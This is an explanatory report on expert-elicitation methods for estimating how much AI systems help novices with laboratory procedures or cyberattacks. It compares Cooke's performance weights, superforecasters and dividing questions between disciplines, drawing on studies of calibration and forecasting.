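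These results are "in-sample", meaning the analysts judged the weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them, so it would be surprising if performance weights lost. A fairer test would compare both methods on the questions the panel was set up to answer, but their true answers rarely become available. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, tested the result on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. With ten seed questions, there are 45 such splits.

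On the held-out questions, performance weights still outscored equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of this happening in at least that many studies would be about 0.001. But the margin was much smaller, with a combined score typically about 1.4 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.4 times in-sample. Performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights, but they scored higher overall because they produced much narrower ranges.

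Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found the same pattern across 49 studies. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 42 of them, but their average calibration score on held-out questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. They consider the lower calibration a small drawback, since doubling the information score roughly halves the width of the ranges.

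Whether narrower ranges are worth a greater risk of surprise depends on the decision. They are useful to someone comparing the costs of two policies. A company that wants to know whether an AI system could multiply the number of successful attacks may care more about avoiding surprises, and could reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give. The combined score can't show which ranges are better for a given decision, because the model uses the same measure to set the weights.

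Cooke and his co-authors also compared point estimates. Simply averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times as large as using the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as large as using the median of an equally weighted distribution. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging whole distributions, which requires no seed questions. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by about 12% in-sample. In a study of food-borne illness by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of both kinds of pooled distribution were close to 200.

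The gains also vary widely between studies. Colson and Cooke contrast a study of biological agents, where performance weights scored twice as well as equal weights on held-out questions, with the San Diego study, where they scored less than half as well. Neither the number of experts nor the number of seed questions predicted how well performance weights would do. The best predictor was the calibration score of the best expert, which was only 0.03 in San Diego. In about a fifth of the 33 studies, no expert scored above 0.05, so an organiser who adopts the model for a new subject may find no expert worth extra weight.

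### Clemen's criticism and the replies

The decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to test the weights on questions that had not been used to set them. In 2008 he took 14 studies, removed one seed question at a time, set the weights with the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Cooke's 2013 paper reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same technique in two analyses, one of which found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, while the other found no significant advantage across 40.

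Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and he used a coin to explain why. One expert says the chance of heads is 80%, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, their records are equally good, so they get equal weight and their combined chance of heads is 50%. If a tester removes one tail, the remaining tosses have one more head than tails, and the first expert's record becomes four times as good as the second's. His weight rises to 80%, and the combined chance of heads rises to 68%. The weighted panel then gives the removed tail a 32% chance, though with the full record it would give tails 50% on a new toss. The same happens in reverse if the tester removes a head. After ten such tests, the panel's likelihood score is about a hundredth of what it should be.

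Cooke is right that removing a question creates a bias, since it tends to give more weight to whoever answered that question badly. The more recent tests reduce this problem by holding out several questions. They use software from a separate team, led by Justin Eggstaff, which had found an advantage for performance weights in 45 of 62 studies. But the bias is large only because the weights are unstable, which is a weakness of the method. In a nuclear-safety study with 23 seed questions, removing a single question could move one expert's weight anywhere from 41% to 100%. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight in at least one of the 560 ways of splitting the questions, and for seven of them that weight ranged from 0% to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that these tests support the method in general but do not validate the particular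 weights that any one panel produces.

With weights this unstable, the differences between experts might be only noise. Cooke and his co-authors tested this by making 1,000 scrambled panels for each of the 49 studies. For each seed question, they randomly reassigned the real experts' answers to a set of imaginary experts, so an imaginary expert might have one real expert's answer to the first question and another's to the second. If the real experts differed only by luck, the scrambled panels should have looked much like the real ones.

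The real panel's average calibration score was above 95% of the scrambled ones in 20 studies, whereas luck alone should have produced that result in two or three. The worst real experts also scored lower than scrambling could easily explain. So some people are better calibrated than others, at least across one set of seed questions. Cooke and colleagues estimate, though, that the differences may be pure luck in about a fifth of the studies. The test also uses only the seed questions, so it can't show whether the same people would do better on the real ones.

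Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), who had developed and tested the IDEA protocol, provide a more independent case study in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*. Fifty-eight people in eight groups had used IDEA to answer 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers applied Cooke's weights to their second-round estimates. To do this, they rescaled each person's range to 90% confidence and treated the best guess as the median. The typical group's calibration score was 0.36 with equal weights and no better with performance weights. The information score rose from 1.14 to about 1.6 with the better-performing versions of the weights, but some of these versions made a few groups' best guesses less accurate than the median individual's. Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and warn that it is not guaranteed. They tested the weights on the same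 questions used to set them, which if anything should have favoured the weights. The study also shows that organisers can combine the two approaches by having a panel discuss the questions and then weighting its second estimates by performance.

### What makes a good seed question?

The method rests on the assumption that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones. Colson and Cooke rule out general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, as seed questions. Experts do no better on these than other people, and their answers don't predict how well they will do on questions in their own field.

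Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by subject and timing. The best ones are predictions in the exact field of interest, such as a figure due in an official report a month after the panel meets. Questions about past data in the same field, or predictions in a neighbouring one, are reasonable. Questions about past data in a neighbouring field are a last resort. Seed questions should also have the same format as the real questions, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over. The specialists who help to write the questions can't serve on the panel, which is a serious drawback in a field with few experts.

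Good questions take a long time to find. Hemming and colleagues struggled to write enough questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers would be known within three to six months, even though the reef is one of the most closely monitored ecosystems in the world. Such questions are easier to write about AI, because new test results appear all the time, but results about what people can do with AI are much rarer.

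The standard model limits what an uplift panel can ask because it works only for quantities that vary continuously, such as percentages, durations and costs. A version for yes-or-no questions exists, but Hanea and Nane report that it has seen little use and needs many more seed questions. They also say that organisers should not mix the two types of question. A panel that wants to ask whether a particular attack will happen next year would have to reword the question or use another method.

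The other problem is that the true answer may be zero, since it is quite possible that no novice succeeds at a hard laboratory task. The model requires each expert's 5% quantile to be above the lowest possible value, so a true answer of zero falls into the bottom bin for every expert, even one who was almost sure that everybody would fail. Hemming and colleagues had this problem with two of their reef questions. When they adjusted the true answers to be very slightly above the lowest value an expert could give, the calibration scores of many groups improved. They recommend avoiding questions about counts that are often zero.

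### Seed questions for a mixed panel

If all the seed questions were about virology, an AI specialist could in principle still earn a good calibration score by giving wide ranges that reflect how little he knows, but a virologist's ranges would be narrower. If both had calibration scores of 0.83, and information scores of 1.2 for the virologist and 0.4 for the AI specialist, the virologist would have 75% of the weight. With seed questions about AI progress, the AI specialist could easily have the larger weight. The organisers would therefore decide which discipline counts for more when they chose the questions, even though the test was meant to make that decision for them.

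An obvious remedy is to take seed questions from both fields. Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced selection whenever a panel covers more than one discipline, though they add that researchers don't yet know how well experts can extend their knowledge to neighbouring subjects. Balance makes the test fairer, but it can leave specialists from both fields with no weight. Suppose there are ten questions on virology and ten on AI. On virology, the true values fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the virologist's four ranges, which is the best possible result. On AI, where she is badly overconfident, they fall 4, 1, 1, 4. The AI specialist does the reverse. Each totals 5, 5, 5, 5, which gives a statistic of 20.4 and a calibration score of about 0.0001. With a cut-off of 0.05, neither gets any weight, even on questions in their own field. A third person who knows little about either subject, but is well aware of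 it, might total 2, 8, 8, 2, score 0.62 and so decide the panel's answer alone.

A virologist who is overconfident about AI could badly distort an estimate that depends on both fields, so there is a case for giving her no weight, but doing so discards what she knows about virology. This is a realistic danger, since the standard version of the weights gave everything to one expert in 15 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. Hanea and Nane defend this by saying that the experts with no weight have usually contributed knowledge that the others also had. That is plausible when everyone on a panel studies the same subject, but much less so when a virologist has all the weight and the only people who understand the AI system have none.

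Another remedy is to use seed questions that, like the real ones, require knowledge of both fields, such as questions about the results of past uplift trials. A study of oysters used a similar approach to estimate how a parasite would affect a species it had only recently begun to infect. There were no data on this, so the organisers wrote seed questions about the same parasite in a different oyster and about a related parasite in the same oyster. For uplift, the equivalent would be questions about how much the current AI system helped with a different laboratory task, and how much an older system helped with the same one.

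A trial with a control group can also test both halves of an uplift estimate, because it supplies true answers for people who had AI and for people who did not. In the Great Lakes study, experts had to compare the actual lakes with imaginary ones that the new species had never reached, and the seed questions could test only their knowledge of the actual lakes.

Few trials exist, and panellists are likely to have read the published ones. Organisers could partly avoid this problem by using unpublished breakdowns, such as how long participants spent on each step. They could also use confidential trials if the owners allowed it, since seed answers don't have to be public when the panel meets. Ten questions from one trial are a weaker test than ten from different trials. The chi-square calculation assumes independent answers, but an AI specialist who greatly overestimated how much AI helped in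 one trial might miss all ten questions for the same reason, and his score would collapse because of a single misjudgment. Using results from older AI systems may also give higher scores to people who were right to be sceptical then but are slow to notice that the systems have improved.

The third option is to give experts different weights on different questions. The classical model already has a version of this, called item weights, which analysts use more often than fixed weights. Under item weights, the information score is calculated separately for each question, so an expert who gives a wide range on one question has less influence there. This helps if the virologist widens her ranges on AI questions, but not if she is overconfident about them, because her calibration score is the same on every question.

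To measure calibration separately for each field, organisers need separate sets of seed questions. Hanea and Nane suggest going further and using separate panels, each with seed questions from its own discipline, if there is enough money. At 15 questions per panel, this doubles the work of writing them, and someone must also split the uplift question into parts that each discipline can answer alone. Organisers can run many panels at once, as the World Health Organization did when it spread 72 experts over 134 overlapping panels for a study of food-borne diseases. Colson and Cooke report that these experts did worse than those in their 33 studies, possibly because the organisers questioned them remotely instead of in person.

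## The case for relying on proven forecasters, and whether accuracy carries over between fields

In Cooke's model, a panelist who knows little about virology or AI, but recognizes how little they know, can end up determining a mixed panel's answer alone. Some people would give such panelists that role on purpose, taking the panel's numbers from superforecasters and having the AI specialists and domain scientists supply evidence and arguments instead of votes.

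The main argument for relying on proven forecasters is that forecasting is a skill of its own. Suppose a panel has to estimate how many novices in 100 will finish a laboratory procedure with AI help. A virologist will probably think through the procedure step by step. A good forecaster starts from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. If 6 in 100 novices finished similar procedures in earlier trials, she starts at 6 and adjusts for differences, such as a newer AI system. She then changes her estimate a little whenever relevant news arrives.

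A proven forecaster has had a lot of feedback on her predictions. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) point out in *Expert Status and Performance* that weather forecasters make predictions under their own names and find out within days whether they were right. A virologist learns quickly whether an experiment worked, but hardly anyone asks her for a probability beforehand and scores it afterwards. Without a score, mistakes are easy to explain away. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe two common excuses, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. An AI specialist who predicted a large uplift that didn't appear can always say that the next model will produce it.

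### Tetlock's study of political experts

Much of this argument goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from 284 experts over about 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts worked in politics, universities, business and journalism, and forecast events inside and outside their own fields, according to the WNYC Studios radio programme *The Guessing Game*. Each question had three possible outcomes. In an example from Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among the three outcomes.

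Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well a person separates things that will happen from things that won't. Someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all. Tetlock and colleagues count about 29,000 predictions. The radio programme gives a figure of more than 82,000, probably because it counts the three probabilities in each answer separately.

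The experts Tetlock studied were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Those who were uncomfortable with ambiguity, whom he called "hedgehogs", did worse than the more flexible "foxes". The hedgehogs were especially likely to exaggerate how well they did on long-range forecasts in their own field, which is the kind of forecast an uplift panel asks specialists to make.

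The study probably understated how well experts can forecast. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the experts had little incentive to do their best, because there was no formal competition and Tetlock had promised them anonymity. Econlib (2005) objected that he had asked about controversial questions, so the results did not show that experts are overconfident about the core findings of their fields. On an uplift panel, the size of the uplift is a controversial question, but much of what a virologist contributes, such as how often a cell culture dies, is closer to a core finding.

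### The tournament that produced superforecasters

Five university-based research groups competed in the forecasting tournament that IARPA began in 2011. Tetlock helped lead the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe its first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. Volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could change their forecasts until a question closed.

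The organisers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Mellers and colleagues also add the squared error for the opposite outcome, which doubles these figures, so always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

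The researchers assigned volunteers at random to different conditions. Some had about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to look for base rates, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. Some worked alone and others in teams. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. After the first year, the researchers put the best 2% of forecasters, 60 people, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if these people had only been lucky.

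| Average Brier score in year 2, on a scale of 0 to 2 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained people in ordinary teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in the last week. This is a large advantage, and a record built on so many questions is much harder to get by luck than a good score on ten seed questions. But the superforecasters' scores also improved a great deal as the deadline approached and more news came in, whereas an uplift panel usually answers once, long before anyone knows the result.

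It is also unclear how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from their own ability, because they worked with other excellent forecasters and knew that the researchers thought highly of them. Tetlock and colleagues wanted further experiments to find out how they would have done without being labelled superforecasters. These scores also compare them with other volunteers, so they can't show that superforecasters beat specialists in each question's subject.

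The researchers' statistical methods improved accuracy more than their choice of people did. The project's best combined forecasts were 60% more accurate than the simple average of untrained people working alone. Tetlock and colleagues attribute roughly 10% improvements to each of recruitment, training and working conditions, and a further 35% to better ways of combining forecasts. One of these methods, "extremizing", moves the average away from 50%. If several people say 70% for different reasons, their reasons together may justify a higher figure. For example, squaring the odds turns 70% (7 to 3) into about 84% (49 to 9). Extremizing could easily push an uplift panel's forecast too far from 50% if its members have all read the same benchmark results, because it would count the same reason several times.

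The usual advice to make small updates also needs some qualification. According to Tetlock and colleagues, forecasters sometimes overreacted to news, but underreacting was the bigger problem. Because AI systems are changing quickly, a forecaster who stays close to last year's base rate could be badly wrong.

### Why uplift questions may be different

Roger Cooke, in an article for Resources (2016), divides research on expert judgment into two "hemispheres". In one, scientists and engineers typically have about ten carefully chosen experts estimate uncertain quantities. In the other, psychologists ask for the probabilities of newsworthy events. Superforecasters made their reputation predicting such events, but the number of novices who can finish a laboratory procedure is the kind of quantity that scientists and engineers ask experts to estimate.

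Each part of the forecaster's method is harder to apply to AI uplift. There are hardly any past cases to supply a base rate. Jackson and colleagues expect this problem to get worse, because as attackers use AI in ways that are hard to notice, it will become difficult to tell what they could have done without it. Feedback is also scarce, and waiting for a catastrophe to check a risk model would defeat the model's purpose. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters about dangers as far off as 2100, but nobody can score those answers yet.

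Superforecasters must also decide how much to believe specialists who disagree, such as an AI specialist who puts the chance of success at 50% and a virologist who puts it at 3%. The organisers faced the same decision before they hired a superforecaster, and she may know less about either subject than the organisers do. Her advantages are practice in weighing conflicting claims and having no professional stake in the answer.

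Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop of 22 experts said that some generalists could compete with domain specialists on certain estimates, but doubted whether this would hold for problems as technical and new as AI risk. The report leaves open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a model's capability would help with a specific step of a cyberattack. This is a summary of opinions, but forecasters' accuracy can be tested, since a few uplift questions are resolved within months. Superforecasters have forecast the result of one laboratory trial.

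### Do specialists know more facts?

People who would rather rely on specialists may be claiming that specialists know more facts, that they are better calibrated, or that they are better at predicting the results of experiments. A virologist could know which step of a procedure usually fails and still give ranges that are much too narrow. She could also be well calibrated but no better than a student at guessing which of two experiments will work. Researchers outside AI have tested all three claims, but none of the studies below reports results for AI specialists separately, so the evidence is more informative about domain scientists than about AI specialists.

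The claim about facts has the most support. Burgman and colleagues cite earlier research showing that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do. In their own study, they tested whether the most respected experts know the most. They held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010 with 123 life scientists and other professionals from areas such as public health, biosecurity and frog biology. Participants rated their own and each other's expertise from 0 to 10, then answered five to ten factual questions about their field, discussed them and answered again.

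People's ratings of their own expertise closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with a correlation of 0.85, even though some had only heard each other speak for a minute. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, and none of the correlations between status and accuracy was statistically significant, before or after the discussion. However, people with higher status gave somewhat better answers after the discussion in five of the six workshops, and the groups of 13 to 25 people were too small to detect a modest effect. So status may help a little, but an organiser who invites only the most eminent virologists can't count on getting the most accurate ones.

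Accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops, a much better result than Dalkey got with his students. The average answer after discussion was usually at least as good as the most respected participant's first answer.

### Are they better calibrated?

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* Everyone answered four questions about the situation at the end of the year, giving a best guess and a range that they were 75% sure contained the truth. A well-calibrated person would expect about three of the four ranges to contain the truth.

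| | Experts | Most numerate quarter of the public | Whole public sample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths (median guess) | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections (median guess) | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide (median guess) | 10 | 30 | 50 | about 4.6 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK (median guess) | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | about 11.8 |
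| Average number of ranges containing the outcome | 1.82 | 0.68 | 0.49 | |

The experts were clearly better calibrated than the public, but still very overconfident. Some of their advantage probably came from knowing more facts. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts had seen early estimates of how deadly the virus was, which would explain why they did so well on the two questions about death rates. Their median guess for the number of deaths, which required predicting how the epidemic would develop, was only slightly better than the public's.

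The four questions are closely related, so one misjudgment could make several answers wrong. The survey also asked for the best guess before the range, reversing the IDEA protocol's order, which may have made people look more overconfident than they were. The "experts" were mostly statisticians and mathematical modellers, with 19 epidemiologists and one virologist. Their advantage may have come from experience with data and uncertainty as much as from knowledge of disease.

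The public is also the wrong comparison for anyone choosing between specialists and superforecasters. Recchia and colleagues warn against concluding that specialists would beat practised forecasters, and cite a case in which forecasters on the website Metaculus appear to have beaten infectious-disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. They also describe a less clear case. In early May 2020, a group of experts predicted 256,000 COVID-19 deaths in the United States that year, with an 80% range of 118,000 to 1.2 million. Metaculus forecasters predicted 197,000, with a range of 120,000 to 460,000. The official count was 379,705. Both ranges contained it, and the forecasters' range was much narrower, but the experts' central estimate was closer.

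Differences in calibration among specialists are harder to find. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, age, academic title and type of employer had no clear effect on calibration, though participants who had published at least one technical report or scientific paper seemed somewhat better calibrated than the rest. The evidence therefore supports the claim that specialists are better calibrated than the public, but does not show that they are better calibrated than proven forecasters.

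### Do they predict experiments better?

Predicting the results of an experiment is closest to what an uplift panel has to do. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, used an experiment in which 9,861 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. The workers were in 18 groups with different incentives, such as payment per point or a donation to charity. The researchers showed forecasters the results for three groups and asked them to predict the average score in each of the other 15.

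The forecasters included 208 academics, mostly in economics and psychology, as well as students and 762 online workers who had not taken part in the original experiment. Measured by average error, the academics predicted better than the online workers, missing by about 170 points compared with 272. Averaging all the academics' forecasts reduced the error to about 94 points, or 5% of the typical score, and was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. Averaging just five academics' forecasts gave an error of 114 points, which is good evidence for pooling.

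Among the academics, though, those with more expertise were not more accurate. Professors with more citations or higher rank were, if anything, less accurate. Behavioural economists did no better than other economists or psychologists, and people who had written a paper about a particular incentive were no better at predicting its effect. Having run studies with the same kind of online workers made no difference either.

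The academics' advantage also disappeared when the researchers looked only at how people ranked the 15 incentives. Individual academics, undergraduates, business students and online workers did about equally well. When the researchers averaged each group's forecasts, the online workers' ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the academics. The online workers had a good idea of which incentives would work best, but guessed too low for all of them. A panel might therefore manage with generalists if it only has to say which of several AI systems helps novices most, but specialists were better at forecasting levels, which a panel must get right to say whether uplift exceeds a legal or company threshold.

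Biologists did worse in Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* For each attempt to repeat a well-known mouse experiment, 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees estimated the probability that the new result would be statistically significant in the same direction as the original, and the probability that the effect would be at least as large. The researchers' estimates averaged about 75% and 50%. All five replications with results available when the study came out had failed on both measures.

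The researchers' average Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. On three experiments that both groups forecast, they were somewhat better than the trainees at predicting statistical significance (0.43 against 0.51), but not at predicting the size of the effect. Researchers who had published work closely related to an experiment were no better at predicting significance. They scored 0.61, compared with 0.52 for the others, although this difference could be due to chance. Researchers with stronger publication records overall were slightly more accurate, which was not true of the economists.

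A base rate would have made the researchers' forecasts much more accurate. Benjamin and colleagues mention that scientists at the drug company Amgen had already failed to reproduce 89% of a set of preclinical cancer studies. Anyone who had given each new attempt an 11% chance of success would have had a Brier score of about 0.01, because every replication failed. This is the most persuasive form of the superforecasters' argument, but no superforecasters took part, and it is easy to pick the right base rate once the results are known. Any pessimistic forecaster would also have scored well, so the study can't show whether the researchers could have told a sound experiment from an unsound one.

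Uplift panels often also have to judge whether a result from one group of people or one task will hold for another. In a follow-up study, *Stability of Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2022) asked experts how much the results of their experiment would change with different participants and tasks. The experts' forecasts were not very informative, and assuming that the results would stay the same worked better. A panel asked to extrapolate from a trial with students to a criminal group may have the same difficulty.

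The best evidence for choosing forecasters by their record comes from the first key-pressing study. DellaVigna and Pope tried to identify the best forecasters from their accuracy on one incentive, their effort on the survey and their confidence, then tested the choice on the other incentives. The average forecast of 20 students from the top fifth was wrong by 76 points and that of 20 of the best online workers by 81, compared with 101 for 20 academics. Choosing the best academics in the same way brought no improvement, which suggests that a short test may be more useful for finding good generalists than for ranking specialists. But the test question came from the same experiment as the questions it predicted. Expecting people who forecast politics accurately to be accurate about cell cultures requires a much bigger assumption.

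## The case for giving each discipline its own part of the question

When a panel estimates how many novices will finish a laboratory procedure with an AI system's help, the AI specialist has to guess how hard the laboratory work is, and the virologist has to guess how good the system's advice is. Supporters of dividing the question think these guesses cause much of the disagreement between the two fields. They would ask the AI specialist only what the system can do, and the virologist only what people could achieve with that help. A separate integrator would combine the answers.

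With equal weights, the AI specialist's guess about laboratory work counts as much as the virologist's knowledge of it. The standard version of Cooke's model can discard what the virologist knows about viruses because she is overconfident about AI. Superforecasters still have to decide which specialist to believe. If the organisers divide the question, they only have to decide which specialists know more about each part, which is usually much easier than deciding which specialists understand uplift.

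Engineers have long estimated the probability of rare disasters in a similar way. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which the US nuclear regulator broke a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, gave each one a probability and calculated the overall probability from these.

### An example with two factors

Suppose a panel has to estimate the chance that a novice with AI help will finish a procedure. The organisers split this into the chance that the AI gives sound advice and the chance that a novice given sound advice carries it out successfully.

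| | Sound advice | Successful execution, given sound advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialist | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% |
| Biologist | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Each field's own factor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% |

Averaging the two totals gives 25.5%, and averaging each factor before multiplying gives a similar 22.5%. Both are far above 9% because they include the AI specialist's guess that half of all novices could do the laboratory work.

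The split also shows where the two people disagree. Their totals differ by a factor of 7.5, which combines a factor of 1.5 for the advice and a factor of 5 for the execution. An organiser with one afternoon for discussion should therefore spend most of it discussing the laboratory work.

The 9% is the novices' success rate with AI, so the panel still has to compare it with their success rate without AI. If 3% would succeed using textbooks and search engines, the uplift is 6 percentage points, or a ratio of 3. The biologist would normally supply the 3% as well.

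### When is 9% the better answer?

Each specialist has to be reasonably accurate about their own factor, though not perfect. If the AI specialist is right that the advice is sound 90% of the time, the product of the two factors (9%) is closer to the truth than the average of the totals (25.5%) whenever fewer than about 19% of novices with sound advice succeed. If 30% of them succeed, the true answer is 27%, and averaging the totals would have been much more accurate.

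The evidence is mixed on whether specialists judge their own part of the question accurately. They tend to know more facts about their field, but the cancer researchers and economists who had worked most closely on a topic were no better at predicting the results of experiments on it. The machine-learning experts who forecast METR's software trial did badly, but they had to judge the AI and the developers together, so their forecasts don't show how well they would have judged the AI alone.

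The product also leaves out novices who succeed despite unsound advice. This hardly matters in the example. If 2% of novices with unsound advice succeeded, the total would rise from 9% to 9.2%. But if the system gave sound advice only 10% of the time, the product would be 1%, and the novices it left out would add another 1.8 percentage points.

Finally, both specialists have to mean the same thing by "sound advice". The biologist may be imagining correct written instructions, while the AI specialist is thinking of a system that looks at photographs of a failed cell culture and suggests what went wrong. That kind of help also affects execution, and if it raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, the true answer would again be 27%. The biologist can't allow for this unless she knows what the system does, but the question was divided so that she wouldn't need to know.

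One remedy is to have the AI specialist describe several levels of help and say how likely each one is. He might give a 10% chance of unsound advice, a 60% chance of sound written instructions and a 30% chance of sound instructions with help when things go wrong. The biologist then estimates the success rate at each level. If she answers 0%, 10% and 30%, the overall estimate, weighted by his probabilities, is 15%. The biologist no longer has to guess about AI, but this method takes more work and the two specialists have to talk before they answer.

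### Dependence in a longer chain

Dependence between steps causes bigger errors when there are more steps. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps, and a new model is equally likely to be good at this kind of work, completing each step 90% of the time, or poor at it, completing each step 10% of the time. Someone estimating any single step will say 50%, and multiplying five such estimates gives about 3%.

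The true figure is about 30%, which is the average for a good model that completes all five steps 59% of the time and a poor one that almost never does. This is nearly ten times the result of multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Multiplying gives too low a figure because it treats the model as if it might be good at the first step and poor at the second.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one assumes that all earlier steps succeeded, which is how Anterola and colleagues define them in their formula for an attack. In the example, a model that has completed the first step is probably a good one, so its chance of completing the second is 82%. But an expert who sees only the second step has no reason to give that figure. Working it out requires knowing what success at one step implies about the model's ability at another, which is partly a question about AI and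 partly about cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between stages.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe raised the same problem. Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that helps write malware probably also helps it evade detection. With 5 parameters, there are 10 pairs that might be correlated, and with 10 parameters there are 45. Estimates of all these correlations might be too uncertain to be worth including.

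Participants also doubted that very detailed models were worth building with the available data, because such models can give a false sense of accuracy. So a panel that divides the question should probably split it into only a few parts, at the points where one discipline's knowledge ends and another's begins.

### The earthquake dispute

Researchers who study earthquake risk were dividing questions this way by the 1980s. To estimate how often the ground under a nuclear power plant will shake violently, they need to know where and how often earthquakes start, and how much the ground moves at various distances from them. Two large American studies estimated this for plants east of the Rocky Mountains, one by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the nuclear regulator and the other by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body.

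*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that Livermore questioned its experts about earthquake sources and ground motion in separate exercises. EPRI asked teams of geoscientists about the sources, while its own analysts combined several models of ground motion.

The two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order of danger, but Livermore's mean estimates were much higher. The medians were closer together. The National Research Council, which reviewed the later guidance, explains that when estimates differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, the largest ones dominate the mean. If four experts put the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 1 in 4,800, or about 21 times the estimate given by the first four.

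Part of the trouble was an outlier among Livermore's five experts on ground movement. Analysts who compared the studies calculated Livermore's results both with and without that expert. Budnitz and colleagues write that in some studies a single outlier had swamped everyone else's estimates, and that this was a primary reason for their new procedure.

Livermore's first investigation found other causes too. The studies had used different cut-offs for the smallest earthquake that counted and different models of ground movement, and only Livermore had corrected for local site conditions. A later investigation there concluded that the underlying cause was how the organisers had questioned the experts. Correcting for this reduced the gap between the average results from orders of magnitude to small factors.

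Both studies had divided the question, so dividing it doesn't produce agreement on its own. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that experts also differed significantly within each study. On an uplift panel, asking only biologists about laboratory work would remove the AI specialists' guesses, but the biologists might still disagree with each other or misunderstand the question.

### Proponents, evaluators and the integrator

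In response, the nuclear regulator, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose seven members wrote the 1997 guidance. They concluded that many of the worst problems came from how organisers used experts, and that confusion about each expert's role was one source of trouble.

They therefore separated several roles. A proponent argues for a particular theory, as scientists normally do. An evaluator weighs all the competing theories, including any of their own, and says how credible each one is. An evaluator who gives all the weight to one theory is acting as a proponent again. A resource expert explains a particular set of data. On an uplift panel, an AI specialist who believes that the newest model can guide any novice might speak as a proponent, and someone who had run a laboratory trial could explain its results as a resource expert.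 The same person can take different roles at different times, as long as everyone knows which one they are in.

The integrator combines the judgments and takes responsibility for the result. For a simple issue, this may mean reading the literature and calling a few researchers. For the most contentious issues, the integrator also runs a panel of evaluators and makes sure they challenge each other's reasoning. Budnitz and colleagues expect this job to take two or three people who together understand the science, the risk calculation and the methods for questioning experts.

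Evaluators on such a panel first give their own view, then estimate the range of views that the whole community of informed researchers would hold. The second question is often easier to agree on. In SSHAC's trial workshops, the experts disagreed about which ground motion model they would use if they could use only one, but when they spread weights over all the models, their weights were very similar.

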